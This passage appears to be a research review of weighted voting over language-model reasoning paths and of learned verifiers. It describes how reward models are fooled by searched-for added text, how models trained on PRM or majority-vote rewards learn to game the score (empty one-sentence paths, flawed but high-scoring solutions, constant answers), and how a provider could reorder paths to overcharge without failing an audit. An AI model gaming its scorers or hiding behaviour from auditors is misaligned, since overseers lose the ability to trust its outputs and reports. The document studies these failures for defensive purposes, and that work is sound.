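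Their trained ranker combines this measure with four others: how common the answer is, how long it is, how close in meaning it is to the other answers, and how often paths with the same answer pass through similar intermediate stages. With 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, its relative accuracy gains over the majority vote were 6.8% on PopQA and 8.0% on HotpotQA, both sets of factual questions, and 3.6% on MATH500. A rise from 50% to 54%, for example, would be a relative gain of 8%.

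Coherence doesn't seem to account for most of this. On the factual questions, removing the answer's length or its closeness to the other answers hurt the ranker most, and on MATH500 no single feature mattered much. On HotpotQA, the ranker ranked a popular answer lower if the reasoning in its supporting paths had little in common, whereas on MATH500 it ranked answers higher when paths had reached them independently. Marina and colleagues found that a ranker trained on factual questions did much worse on MATH500 than one trained on mathematics.

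### Faithfulness as a weight

Researchers test faithfulness by changing or removing a model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) describes four such tests from earlier work by Lanham and colleagues. One inserts an error into the written steps, which should affect the answer if the model relies on them. The others reword the steps, replace them with meaningless filler, or ask for the answer without any reasoning.

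In January 2026, Mehta tested whether drawing more paths makes reasoning more faithful. He gave 100 GSM8K problems to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, drawing 1, 5 or 20 paths per problem. A path counted as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave directly. This rule counts a path as faithful even if it turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one, and counts careful reasoning as unfaithful if it confirms a correct direct answer.

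For GPT-5.2, the share of faithful paths was 54% with one path per problem, 51% with five and 50% with twenty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the shares were 27%, 89% and 66%, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks and abandons correct initial answers.

A fault in the experiment is a likelier explanation. The model writes each path independently and the vote affects only the final answer, so drawing more paths shouldn't change the share that passes the test. Claude's direct answers can't easily account for the jump either, because Mehta requested them with randomness turned off. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with exactly 100 problems, so some results were probably missing. GPT-5.2's figures are steadier, as expected if the number of paths made no difference.

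Mehta measured faithfulness but did not use it to weight votes. Wan and colleagues say their method selects the "most faithful" path, but they mean the highest-scoring path among those that reach the winning answer. The score comes from a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers. Neither *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* nor Marina and colleagues' ranker changes the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it.

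Mehta's test would make a poor weight. If only faithful paths could vote, every path that agreed with the model's direct answer would lose its vote, and the direct answer could never win even when it was right. With a single path, DeepSeek-v3.2 was correct on 98% of the problems, yet only 44% of those paths passed the test. Most of the paths that the rule would have discarded must therefore have confirmed a correct direct answer.

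Prefix consistency comes closest to a causal test, because it intervenes by cutting the path and having the model finish it again. But it doesn't show why an answer returns. The steps before the cut may have determined it, or the model might have given that answer whatever it wrote. Prefix consistency gives full weight in both cases, while Mehta's test would tend to classify the second as unfaithful. A test that inserts errors could separate them better, but it would still give a high score to a path whose answer depends on its steps, even if one of them is wrong.

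## What do learned verifiers reward, and what fools them?

A trained verifier learns from steps or solutions labeled right and wrong, so its scores should follow correctness more closely than confidence or coherence does. But training only adjusts the verifier to predict the labels, and it can use any feature of the text that helps. Suppose a tidy closing sentence appears in 80% of the steps labeled correct and 40% of those labeled wrong. A PRM will fit this data better if it doubles its estimated odds of correctness for steps with such a sentence, but it will then also double them for wrong steps that end tidily.

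### What the labels teach

Rollout labels contain many errors. A hard label marks a step correct if at least one of eight completions from it succeeds. If a model recovers from a wrong step one time in five, the label marks that step correct with probability $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more completions to succeed, but PRMs trained on those labels did worse, perhaps because correct steps in hard problems often lead to failure too. Their rollout labels agreed with an AI judge about where the error was in only about 40% of solutions.

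They also trained PRMs on labels from three sources and tested each PRM with best-of-8 and with ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
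| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM that was best at finding errors was the worst at choosing answers, though the differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models often reaching the right answer through faulty steps, especially on harder problems. A strict PRM gives these paths low scores and may choose a path with a wrong answer instead.

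In a weighted vote, being lenient toward a path with faulty steps does no harm if its answer is right, because its weight still goes to the right answer. But a verifier that is lenient toward these paths is probably also lenient toward faulty steps that lead to wrong answers, and the leniency can be extreme. In the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and flawed reasoning, Zhang and colleagues' 7B and 72B PRMs found the error in 56% and 66% of cases. A PRM trained on human labels found it in 33%, Skywork's 7B PRM in 17%, and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of rollout labels, in 4%.

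On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd found the first error in 46% of flawed solutions to GSM8K problems, but in only 4% of those to the much harder Omni-MATH problems. It accepted about 95% of error-free solutions in both sets. It was therefore less useful on hard problems, where a majority vote most needs correcting.

Some PRMs have also come to resemble ORMs. For four of the PRMs Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step received the lowest score in more than 40% of paths. That step usually contains the answer, so a system that scores a path by its lowest step score is often rating the answer and ignoring the earlier steps.

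On PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors, Qwen's 7B process reward model (PRM) accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) attribute errors like these to an imbalance in the training labels, which mark far more steps correct than wrong. In PRM800K, the human-labeled data that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct although only 14.2% of paths are correct throughout, because most wrong paths contain many correct steps.

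The imbalance can explain only part of this. Compared with an even split, a training set with 73.1% correct steps adds about 1.0 to the log-odds of every step, which moves a score of 0.5 to 0.73. The scores of right and wrong steps rise together and keep their order, so raising the pass mark would cancel the effect. Qwen's PRM also learned from rollouts and an AI judge rather than from PRM800K.

A PRM that accepts 69% of wrong steps does little to improve a vote. Suppose a path passes only if the PRM accepts every step, and the PRM's errors are independent. A correct ten-step path then passes 62% of the time, and one with a single wrong step passes 45% of the time. In a vote among the passing paths, a wrong answer reached this way would win if it were more than about 1.4 times as common as the correct one, whereas in a plain majority vote it would only have to be more common.

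### Scoring a solution without its question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from a reward model's input and left only the solution. This changed the scores less than removing half of the solution's steps did. The table shows the effect on best-of-N accuracy, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. In the last column, each solution was paired with an unrelated question.

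| Paths and scorer | Single path | Normal input | No question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Skywork 1.5B PRM | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| 8 from Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-based ORM | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| 8 from Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-based PRM | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

The Qwen result is weak evidence because the scorer adds only 2.1 points even with normal input. The Llama results are more informative. Without the question in the input, the ORM kept 71% of its gain over a single path and the PRM kept 77%.

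The experiment by Xu and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is consistent, not whether it answers the question. A written solution usually repeats much of the question, so a careful human grader could also do fairly well without seeing the question. And when they changed the numbers in the question but kept the solution, scores moved more than under any other change to the question, especially on GSM8K, so the reward models must have been comparing the solution with the question when both were present.

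A misreading could be harder to detect when the path still uses the right numbers. For example, a path can add two amounts when the question asks for their difference, without contradicting itself. Such misreadings can defeat a weighted vote when many paths share them, but Xu and colleagues did not test these cases.

### Rewording and corruption

In the ICML paper *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues compared how PRMs respond to harmless and harmful edits. They used GPT-4o to alter solutions from ProcessBench, then filtered out edits that had not worked as intended. A path's score was its minimum step score for Qwen's 7B PRM, which was trained to locate the first error, and its last step score for Skywork's 7B PRM, which estimates the chance of success. The table gives the average change in a path's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

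| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| More concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, as it should. The PRMs penalized corrupted reasoning much less consistently. A false assumption lowered a path's score by an average of 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork. Qwen's score changes clustered near −1 and near zero, so it still missed some corrupted paths. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, an average change of −0.78 would mean that about one in five corrupted paths received no penalty.

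The paper contradicts itself about how the two verifiers respond to unrelated questions. According to the main text, Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, with changes peaking near −0.8, while Qwen's scores stay high. In the appendix table, reproduced above, Qwen penalizes it more than Skywork does. The table also gives Skywork an average change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more.

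The table may contain an error, since Skywork's average and standard deviation are the same for an unrelated question as for a removed one. Xu and colleagues found that an unrelated question changed a smaller Skywork PRM's scores more than removing the question did, which also supports the main text. Qwen's result remains unexplained, so it is unclear how well either PRM can detect a mismatch.

Tiwari and colleagues describe current PRMs as detecting fluency rather than verifying reasoning. Their edits are poor evidence for this. The original and reworded solutions were all fluent, so the small changes in score between them don't show whether fluency raises a score. The PRMs also missed false assumptions, which is better evidence that they fail to check some of the logic.

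Other studies disagree about length. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened individual steps by repeating or padding them without changing their meaning, and the longer steps consistently scored higher. Tiwari and colleagues found almost no effect from wordier text, but they measured the score of a whole path. Raising the scores of several steps doesn't change the path's minimum step score unless the lowest-scoring step is among them. The two studies may also have tested different PRMs.

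Reward models trained on human preferences vary in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points to a source of length bias in the training data, where longer responses appear too often among the preferred examples. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model favored wordy answers, while newer ones sometimes overcorrected and penalized them.

### Text added to raise a score

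Tiwari and colleagues ran a harsher test than ordinary edits, which aren't designed to fool a PRM. They used an automated search to find text that raised the scores of flawed paths. They ran the search on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then added the text it found to eight flawed AIME 2025 solutions that the search had not used. The table shows the average scores for the AIME 2025 solutions.

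| PRM | No added text | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The smallest PRM's result is hard to dismiss, even with eight paths. Scores can't exceed 1, so an average of 0.924 means each path scored at least 0.39, which is above the original average. Chance could easily account for the small changes in the other two PRMs, because average scores can differ widely between sets of eight before anyone adds text. For example, Qwen's PRM gave the flawed AIME 2024 paths an average of 0.658 and the flawed AIME 2025 paths an average of 0.287.

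Size may explain the difference. The two Skywork PRMs are the best comparison, because Tiwari and colleagues placed the added text after the solution and used the last step score for both. The larger PRM was much harder to fool, but this is only one pair of models. The search may also have been too weak for the larger PRM. A 100-token text gives the search more freedom than a 50-token text, yet the longer text did slightly worse, even on the paths used in the search.

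Qwen's PRM differs from Skywork's 7B PRM in more ways. It has a different training objective, the path's score is the minimum, and the added text came before the solution. Tiwari and colleagues credit the minimum for its resistance. The arithmetic gives some support for this. A PRM scores each step from the question and the text up to that point, so a new step at the end can't change the earlier scores. If the new step scores $r_{\text{new}}$, then

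$$\min(r_1,\dots,r_n,r_{\text{new}})\le\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

Adding a step to the end of a reasoning path can't raise the minimum step score. It can't raise the product either, because each step score is at most 1. It can raise the last step score, since the new step's score replaces the old one.

Text placed before the solution can change how the PRM scores everything after it, so it can still succeed when a path is scored by its minimum. Using the minimum makes this harder because the text has to raise every low-scoring step at once. The average score of the paths the search worked on fell from 0.658 to 0.355 with one added token and was still only 0.437 with 100. Inserting text in that position seems to have lowered the scores by more than the search raised them. Scoring the same Qwen outputs by their last step would help separate the effect of the minimum from that of the training objective,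 but Tiwari and colleagues report no such comparison.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above good reference answers, although random text scored poorly.

### Restating, reordering and sounding certain

In *EST-PRM* (June 2026), Shihab, Afrin and colleagues reported a much larger test using simpler changes. They had a Llama model write solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, then introduced an error into the middle of half of the solutions. After removing unusable cases, they altered the remaining 4,687 paths in three ways that kept the final answer the same: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and adding phrases that express certainty.

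They measured the correlation between score and correctness before and after each change, and the share of paths whose scores rose by more than 10%. Each cell in the last three columns of the table gives the fall in correlation, followed by that share.

| PRM | Original correlation | Steps restated | Steps reordered | Certainty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
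| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |

Restating steps did the most damage to Qwen's and DeepSeek's PRMs, and reordering did the most to Math-Shepherd and Skywork. Expressions of certainty had little effect on any of them. RLHFlow's PRM appears robust because its scores had almost no correlation with correctness to begin with. Neutral filler text lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, which suggests that the harm from restatements was not due to added length alone.

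The effect of restating steps depends on how the system combines step scores. Shihab and colleagues used the average for all five PRMs. If a path has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and $m$ new steps average $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the path's score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r)$$

Adding steps to a path raises its average step score if and only if the new steps average higher than the old ones. For example, a path with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 averages 0.6. Adding four restatements that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.75, although the step that scored 0.1 is still there. If the other scores don't change, the minimum remains 0.1 and the product falls.

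Qwen's high figure of 47.6% may therefore be due more to averaging than to the PRM. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score and found almost no change when they made the text wordier, though they did not add whole steps. Averaging is also an unusual choice for this PRM, since Zhang and colleagues, who built it, multiply the step scores.

The 10% threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.020 to 0.023 counts as inflation even though it would hardly affect a vote. When steps were restated, 22.4% of Math-Shepherd's scores passed the threshold, but its average score fell by 0.027. The table also combines correct and wrong paths, and raising a correct path's score helps the correct answer. For reordering, though, Shihab and colleagues show that Math-Shepherd's scores for the corrupted paths drifted upward while those for correct paths stayed about the same.

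Their correlations also pool easy and hard questions, so a drop in correlation doesn't show how much worse a PRM has become at telling correct paths from wrong ones on the same question.

### AI judges and wording

Shihab and colleagues included one AI judge for comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that graded each path 1 or 0. None of the three changes lowered the correlation between its grades and correctness by more than 0.014. This may be partly because a change in wording can affect a 1-or-0 grade only by reversing it.

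Judges are less steady in other settings. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges that compare two responses, using five languages and several criteria such as truthfulness and safety. On average, the judges favored the response shown first in every language and on every criterion. The effect of length varied by judge. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than human raters did, while two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored them about 2 points less. A judge that scores each path separately avoids the bias toward the first response, but it can still favor longer paths.

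Wording can also hide a failure even when the judge has evidence of it. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges accepted more failed attempts when an AI agent's stated reasoning was rewritten but its actions were left unchanged.

### What a raised score does to a vote

How added text affects a vote depends on which paths' scores it raises. Suppose correct paths average 0.8 and the paths to a wrong answer average 0.305, the starting score in the Skywork 1.5B test. If votes are weighted by raw score, the wrong answer needs 2.6 times as many paths as the correct one to win. If added text raises all of the wrong answer's paths to 0.924, it needs only 87% as many.

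Log-odds weights make the change larger. With no offset, a path scored 0.305 has a weight of −0.82, so it counts against its answer. At 0.924, its weight is 2.50 and it counts in favor. A correct path scored 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, so at these scores the wrong answer needs about 56% as many paths as the correct one to tie.

One altered path has much less influence. If raw scores are the weights, raising its score from 0.305 to 0.924 adds 0.62 to the wrong answer's total, which is less than one extra path scored 0.8 would add. This could decide a close vote among five paths but would rarely matter among 100.

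The text does less harm if it raises the scores of correct and wrong paths alike to about 0.924. The weighted vote then loses the benefit of its verifier but does no worse than plain counting, while best-of-N's accuracy would fall toward that of a single path. Tiwari and colleagues added the text only to flawed paths, so their results don't show which outcome is more likely.

None of these studies measured how accurate a weighted vote was after someone altered the paths or their scores. In these two tests, Tiwari and colleagues measured only changes in score, though they also trained a model to get high PRM scores, and its accuracy stayed below 4%. Shihab and colleagues measured scores and correlations. Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy of final answers, but they used best-of-N and altered the scorer's input equally for every path. Zhang and colleagues also used best-of-N, as did Zheng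 and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues chose final answers by a weighted vote, but they used unaltered paths to compare one PRM with another.

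## What happens when paths are produced to please the scorer?

If the scorer has no influence on how a model writes its paths, wrong paths that score too high arise only by chance and are usually rare. Training the model on the score can make them common, because it raises the probability of whatever scores well. A person or company that gains from the outcome can also add misleading paths to the vote on purpose.

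### Training changes how common the bad paths are

In reinforcement learning, a model writes paths, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write paths like those with high rewards. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the standard formula for where such training ends up if it runs to its optimum. With $s(y)$ for the score of path $y$ and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty,

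$$P_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;P_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose every path to answer $a$ gets that answer's average score $\mu_a$. Training then multiplies the answer's share by a factor proportional to $e^{\mu_a/\beta}$, and the condition for a wrong answer to win a large weighted vote becomes

$$\pi_w\,\mu_w\,e^{\mu_w/\beta}>\pi_c\,\mu_c\,e^{\mu_c/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_c$ are the shares before training. Overrating the wrong answer's paths now both gives them more weight and makes them more common, and the second effect is exponential.

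In the earlier example, one path in two hundred is overrated. Suppose correct paths score 0.8, ordinary wrong paths 0.3 and overrated paths 1.0, and all the overrated paths give the same wrong answer. Before training, that answer would need to be 96 times as common as it is to win the weighted vote.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Overrated paths | Correct paths | Weighted vote returns |
|---|---|---|---|
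| No training | 0.5% | 60.0% | Correct answer |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 93.8% | Correct answer |
| 0.05 | 31.3% | 68.7% | Correct answer |
| 0.04 | 55.3% | 44.7% | Wrong answer |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.5% | Wrong answer |

Mild training on this scorer raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 94%, but stronger training makes it collapse. Drawing more paths then doesn't help, because the wrong answer has the larger expected total score. Real training usually stops before the score is fully maximized, which limits the damage. But it can lead the model to paths that the scorer overrates and that the original model would almost never have written, so no test on ordinary samples would have revealed them.

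### Rewarding a small model with PRM scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, this way on the problems from AIME 2024, with a PRM's score as the only reward. For each problem the model wrote a group of solutions, and each update made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. One run used Skywork's 1.5B PRM, which had been easy to fool with added text, and the other used Qwen's 7B PRM, which had not.

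With Skywork's PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy on the same problems stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. With Qwen's PRM, the average score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what Skywork's PRM was rewarding by rewording the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Before rewording, the PRM gave the original model's solutions an average score of 0.246 and the trained model's 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the trained model's average to 0.472. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style.

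The other 57% survived rewording, but it didn't necessarily come from better reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues call it the "content component" and describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed. A model can learn to include the kinds of steps that a PRM scores highly, and those steps remain after rewording. The 43% is also approximate. Rewording might lower the score of any solution written in a style that raises PRM scores, and Tiwari and colleagues don't report how it affected the original model's solutions in this test.

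In the run with Qwen's PRM, the model instead stopped solving problems and wrote only a one-sentence introduction to a step-by-step solution. With this PRM, a path's score is its lowest step score, so a path that makes no mathematical claims has no wrong step to lower it. Adding a step at the end can't raise the minimum, but leaving out low-scoring steps or the whole solution can.

These empty paths would be fairly harmless in a vote, since they contain no final answer to count. They would do more harm in best-of-N, which might choose one of them over a real solution. The Skywork run is more worrying for a weighted vote, because nearly all its paths were wrong and their average score was about what a good correct path might get. Whether a wrong answer would win depends on how many paths agree on it, which Tiwari and colleagues did not measure.

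The experiment is an extreme case because the model could hardly solve any of the problems. If 3% of its solutions are correct, a group of eight contains a correct one only about 22% of the time. In the other groups, the PRM can only reward differences between wrong solutions. A stronger model or easier problems would have produced more correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment still shows that a PRM's score can approach its maximum while the model learns almost nothing about solving the problems. However, Tiwari and colleagues tested only two PRMs and report no comparison run that rewarded correct answers, so the results don't show how much this model could have improved with a perfect scorer.

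### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A majority vote can also supply the reward. The model answers each training question many times, and each path gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't. This method needs no answer key, so it could extend training to questions that nobody has solved.

Training a model to produce high-scoring paths works surprisingly well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, drawing 32 paths per problem. With each set, accuracy on new competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. For two of the sets, that peak matched the peak from training with correct answers.

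On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed at about the same time as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is the easiest way to get a perfect reward, since its answers always match.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the settings extensively, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also prove a theorem about why agreement is a risky reward. If $p$ is the share of paths that give the majority answer, one full update changes it to $p'$, where

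$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Repeated updates push the share toward 100%, whether or not the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition.

The theorem explains why a wrong majority can become permanent, but not why accuracy collapsed. It assumes that each question's majority answer stays the same throughout training. Every path would then eventually give the original model's majority answer, so a single path would be as accurate as the original vote, which is usually an improvement. Accuracy can fall to almost nothing only if training replaces correct majorities with wrong ones, so what the model learns from one question must change its answers to others.

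In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse in 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. They suggest that the model can fit a few problems with small, local changes, whereas thousands of problems push it toward a general habit. In one test, they trained the model on 32 problems for which its original majority answer was confidently wrong. The model still got those problems wrong, but it improved on two other problem sets.

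### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation for the early success. Each update combines the effects of many questions, and they found that a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong majority therefore does little harm unless the errors on many questions push the model in the same direction.

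They compare the update from majority-vote rewards with the update from correct labels, and measure the part that points in some other direction as a fraction of the correct update. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions have wrong majorities, this fraction approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

as the number of questions per update grows. Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct contributions, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely each kind lines up across questions. If the errors have no direction in common, $\rho_e$ is zero and they cancel, however many there are. As in a weighted vote, accidents average out and shared biases don't.

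The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training. The last column estimates how closely the direction of each reward's average update matches that of the correct update. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative value means the update points away from the correct one.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Match with correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
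| Correct labels, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Trained reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
| Length of the response | not applicable | −0.42 |

Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. Errors tied to length nearly ruined the direction, while the same number of random errors left it intact. The trained reward model fell only slightly short, so a learned scorer can guide training well at the start. The danger is that its bias pushes the same way at every step, while the model changes in response.

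Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward for 20 steps. On MATH-500, majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of a single path by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points from correct labels. But they raised the accuracy of a 64-path majority vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct labels raised it to 84.5%. Most of the benefit came from single paths now giving the answer that a vote would have given before training. A system that already uses a large vote would therefore gain much less.

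Twenty steps are too few to show whether the errors keep canceling. Wilson and colleagues found that, over nine of those steps, the errors built up slightly faster than independent errors would. The collapses in the longer runs suggest that the errors eventually share a common direction, and an obvious candidate is toward giving the same answer every time.

The early success also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. Among the models they trained directly with majority-vote rewards, only those specialized in mathematics improved. A general Qwen model gained for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. Llama3.2-3B learned from majority-vote rewards after they had trained it on worked reasoning, and it learned more if they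 had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Rewarding confidence instead of agreement leads to other failures. When He and colleagues rewarded a path's total probability, the model wrote very short answers, which score higher on that measure. When they rewarded low uncertainty averaged over the tokens, the model repeated itself. Rewarding self-certainty caused slower degradation in their tests, but it led to collapse in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tested.

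Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. Checking accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers showed when to stop, and 1% of DAPO was enough. Taking the majority answers from the original model, instead of updating them as it changed, kept training stable with about the same accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and eventually matched training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Using the original model's answers may have a drawback, because Wilson and colleagues found that such labels gave much less of the correct update, even though they were nearly as accurate.

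### Improving the verifier along with the generator

Training against a scorer is less risky if the scorer improves as the model finds weaknesses in it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes the most developed example. Its scorer, called the verifier, reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek's researchers first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored, rewarding it for predicting those scores.

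A verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if the faults it listed did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the meta-verifier produced those ratings, some of the rise could have come from the verifier learning to get higher ratings without improving its analyses.

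The generator also has to assess its own proofs. Leaving aside a check on format, its reward is

$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, and $R_{\text{self}}$ is high when the generator's own assessment is well founded and close to the verifier's score. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that claims full marks gets nothing, while one that admits the failure and explains it well gets up to 0.24. A sound proof with a sound assessment gets 1.

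As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose flaws the verifier may miss on a single reading. The researchers turned these proofs into new training data for the verifier. They had the verifier analyze each proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to confirm any faults it reported. They then labeled the proof based on the confirmed faults, giving it a 1 if there were none. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments when checked.

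The strongest evidence that the score still tracked correctness comes from grading that didn't depend on the scorer. Mathematicians graded the final proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, the system scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, high scores came with almost no correct answers.

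The two projects differ in too many ways to credit the updated verifier alone. DeepSeek started with a far more capable model, and its verifier reasons in words before it gives a score. The results include no comparison with a generator trained against a fixed verifier. The automatic labels can also reinforce the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier misses a fault in a proof every time, the proof is labeled 1, and the next round of training teaches the verifier that such proofs are sound.

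### Parties with something to gain

If a vote combines reasoning paths from several participants, a dishonest participant can make it return a particular wrong answer without training a model, by submitting enough paths that give that answer. Suppose 60% of the honest paths are correct and score 0.8 each, while 20% give that wrong answer and score 0.5 each. In a majority vote over many paths, the dishonest participant needs to supply about 29% of all the paths to win. If paths are weighted by their raw scores and each dishonest path scores 1, the participant needs about 28%.

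Log-odds weights with no offset lower this to about 8% if each dishonest path scores 0.9999. The attack is easiest when the weight is a participant's own stated confidence, because the participant can claim to be certain. If an independent verifier sets the weights, the dishonest paths must also get high scores from the verifier.

A company that runs the vote may care more about how much it can charge than about whether the answer is right. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers a provider that charges for each reasoning path and promises to stop once the majority is clear. The paper's main stopping rule compares the two most common answers and stops when the estimated probability that the leading answer is truly the more common one reaches 95%. Four matching answers in a row are enough. If one different answer appears before the fourth match,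 the rule requires six matches, and the user pays for seven paths instead of four.

A dishonest provider can exploit this by generating more paths than it needs and reordering them in its report to make it look to the user as if the stopping rule required every path. The extra paths are real samples from the same model, and the final answer still satisfies the rule. The provider inflates the path count and the bill without changing any path's quality score.

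In simulations based on real model answers, the possible overcharge was usually small but occasionally very large. For Llama-3.2-3B on AIME questions, the median was 5 extra paths and the average was 101. On the easier GSM8K questions, the median was zero and the average was 13.5. The provider can add the most paths when two answers are almost equally common, which tends to happen on hard questions. Qiu and colleagues also adapted the method to a version of best-of-N that stops once a path's score passes a target, where the provider again reorders the paths without changing their scores.

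These figures assume that an auditor applies the most powerful statistical test available to the reported sequence. The auditor has to limit false accusations, to at most 10% of honest sequences in the main experiments, and the provider can run the same test and stop adding paths just before the sequence would fail. Making the test stricter or more lenient changed the possible overcharge very little. An auditor who combines evidence from many questions has a better chance of catching a provider that regularly adds paths, because this leaves a pattern that a single sequence can't reveal.

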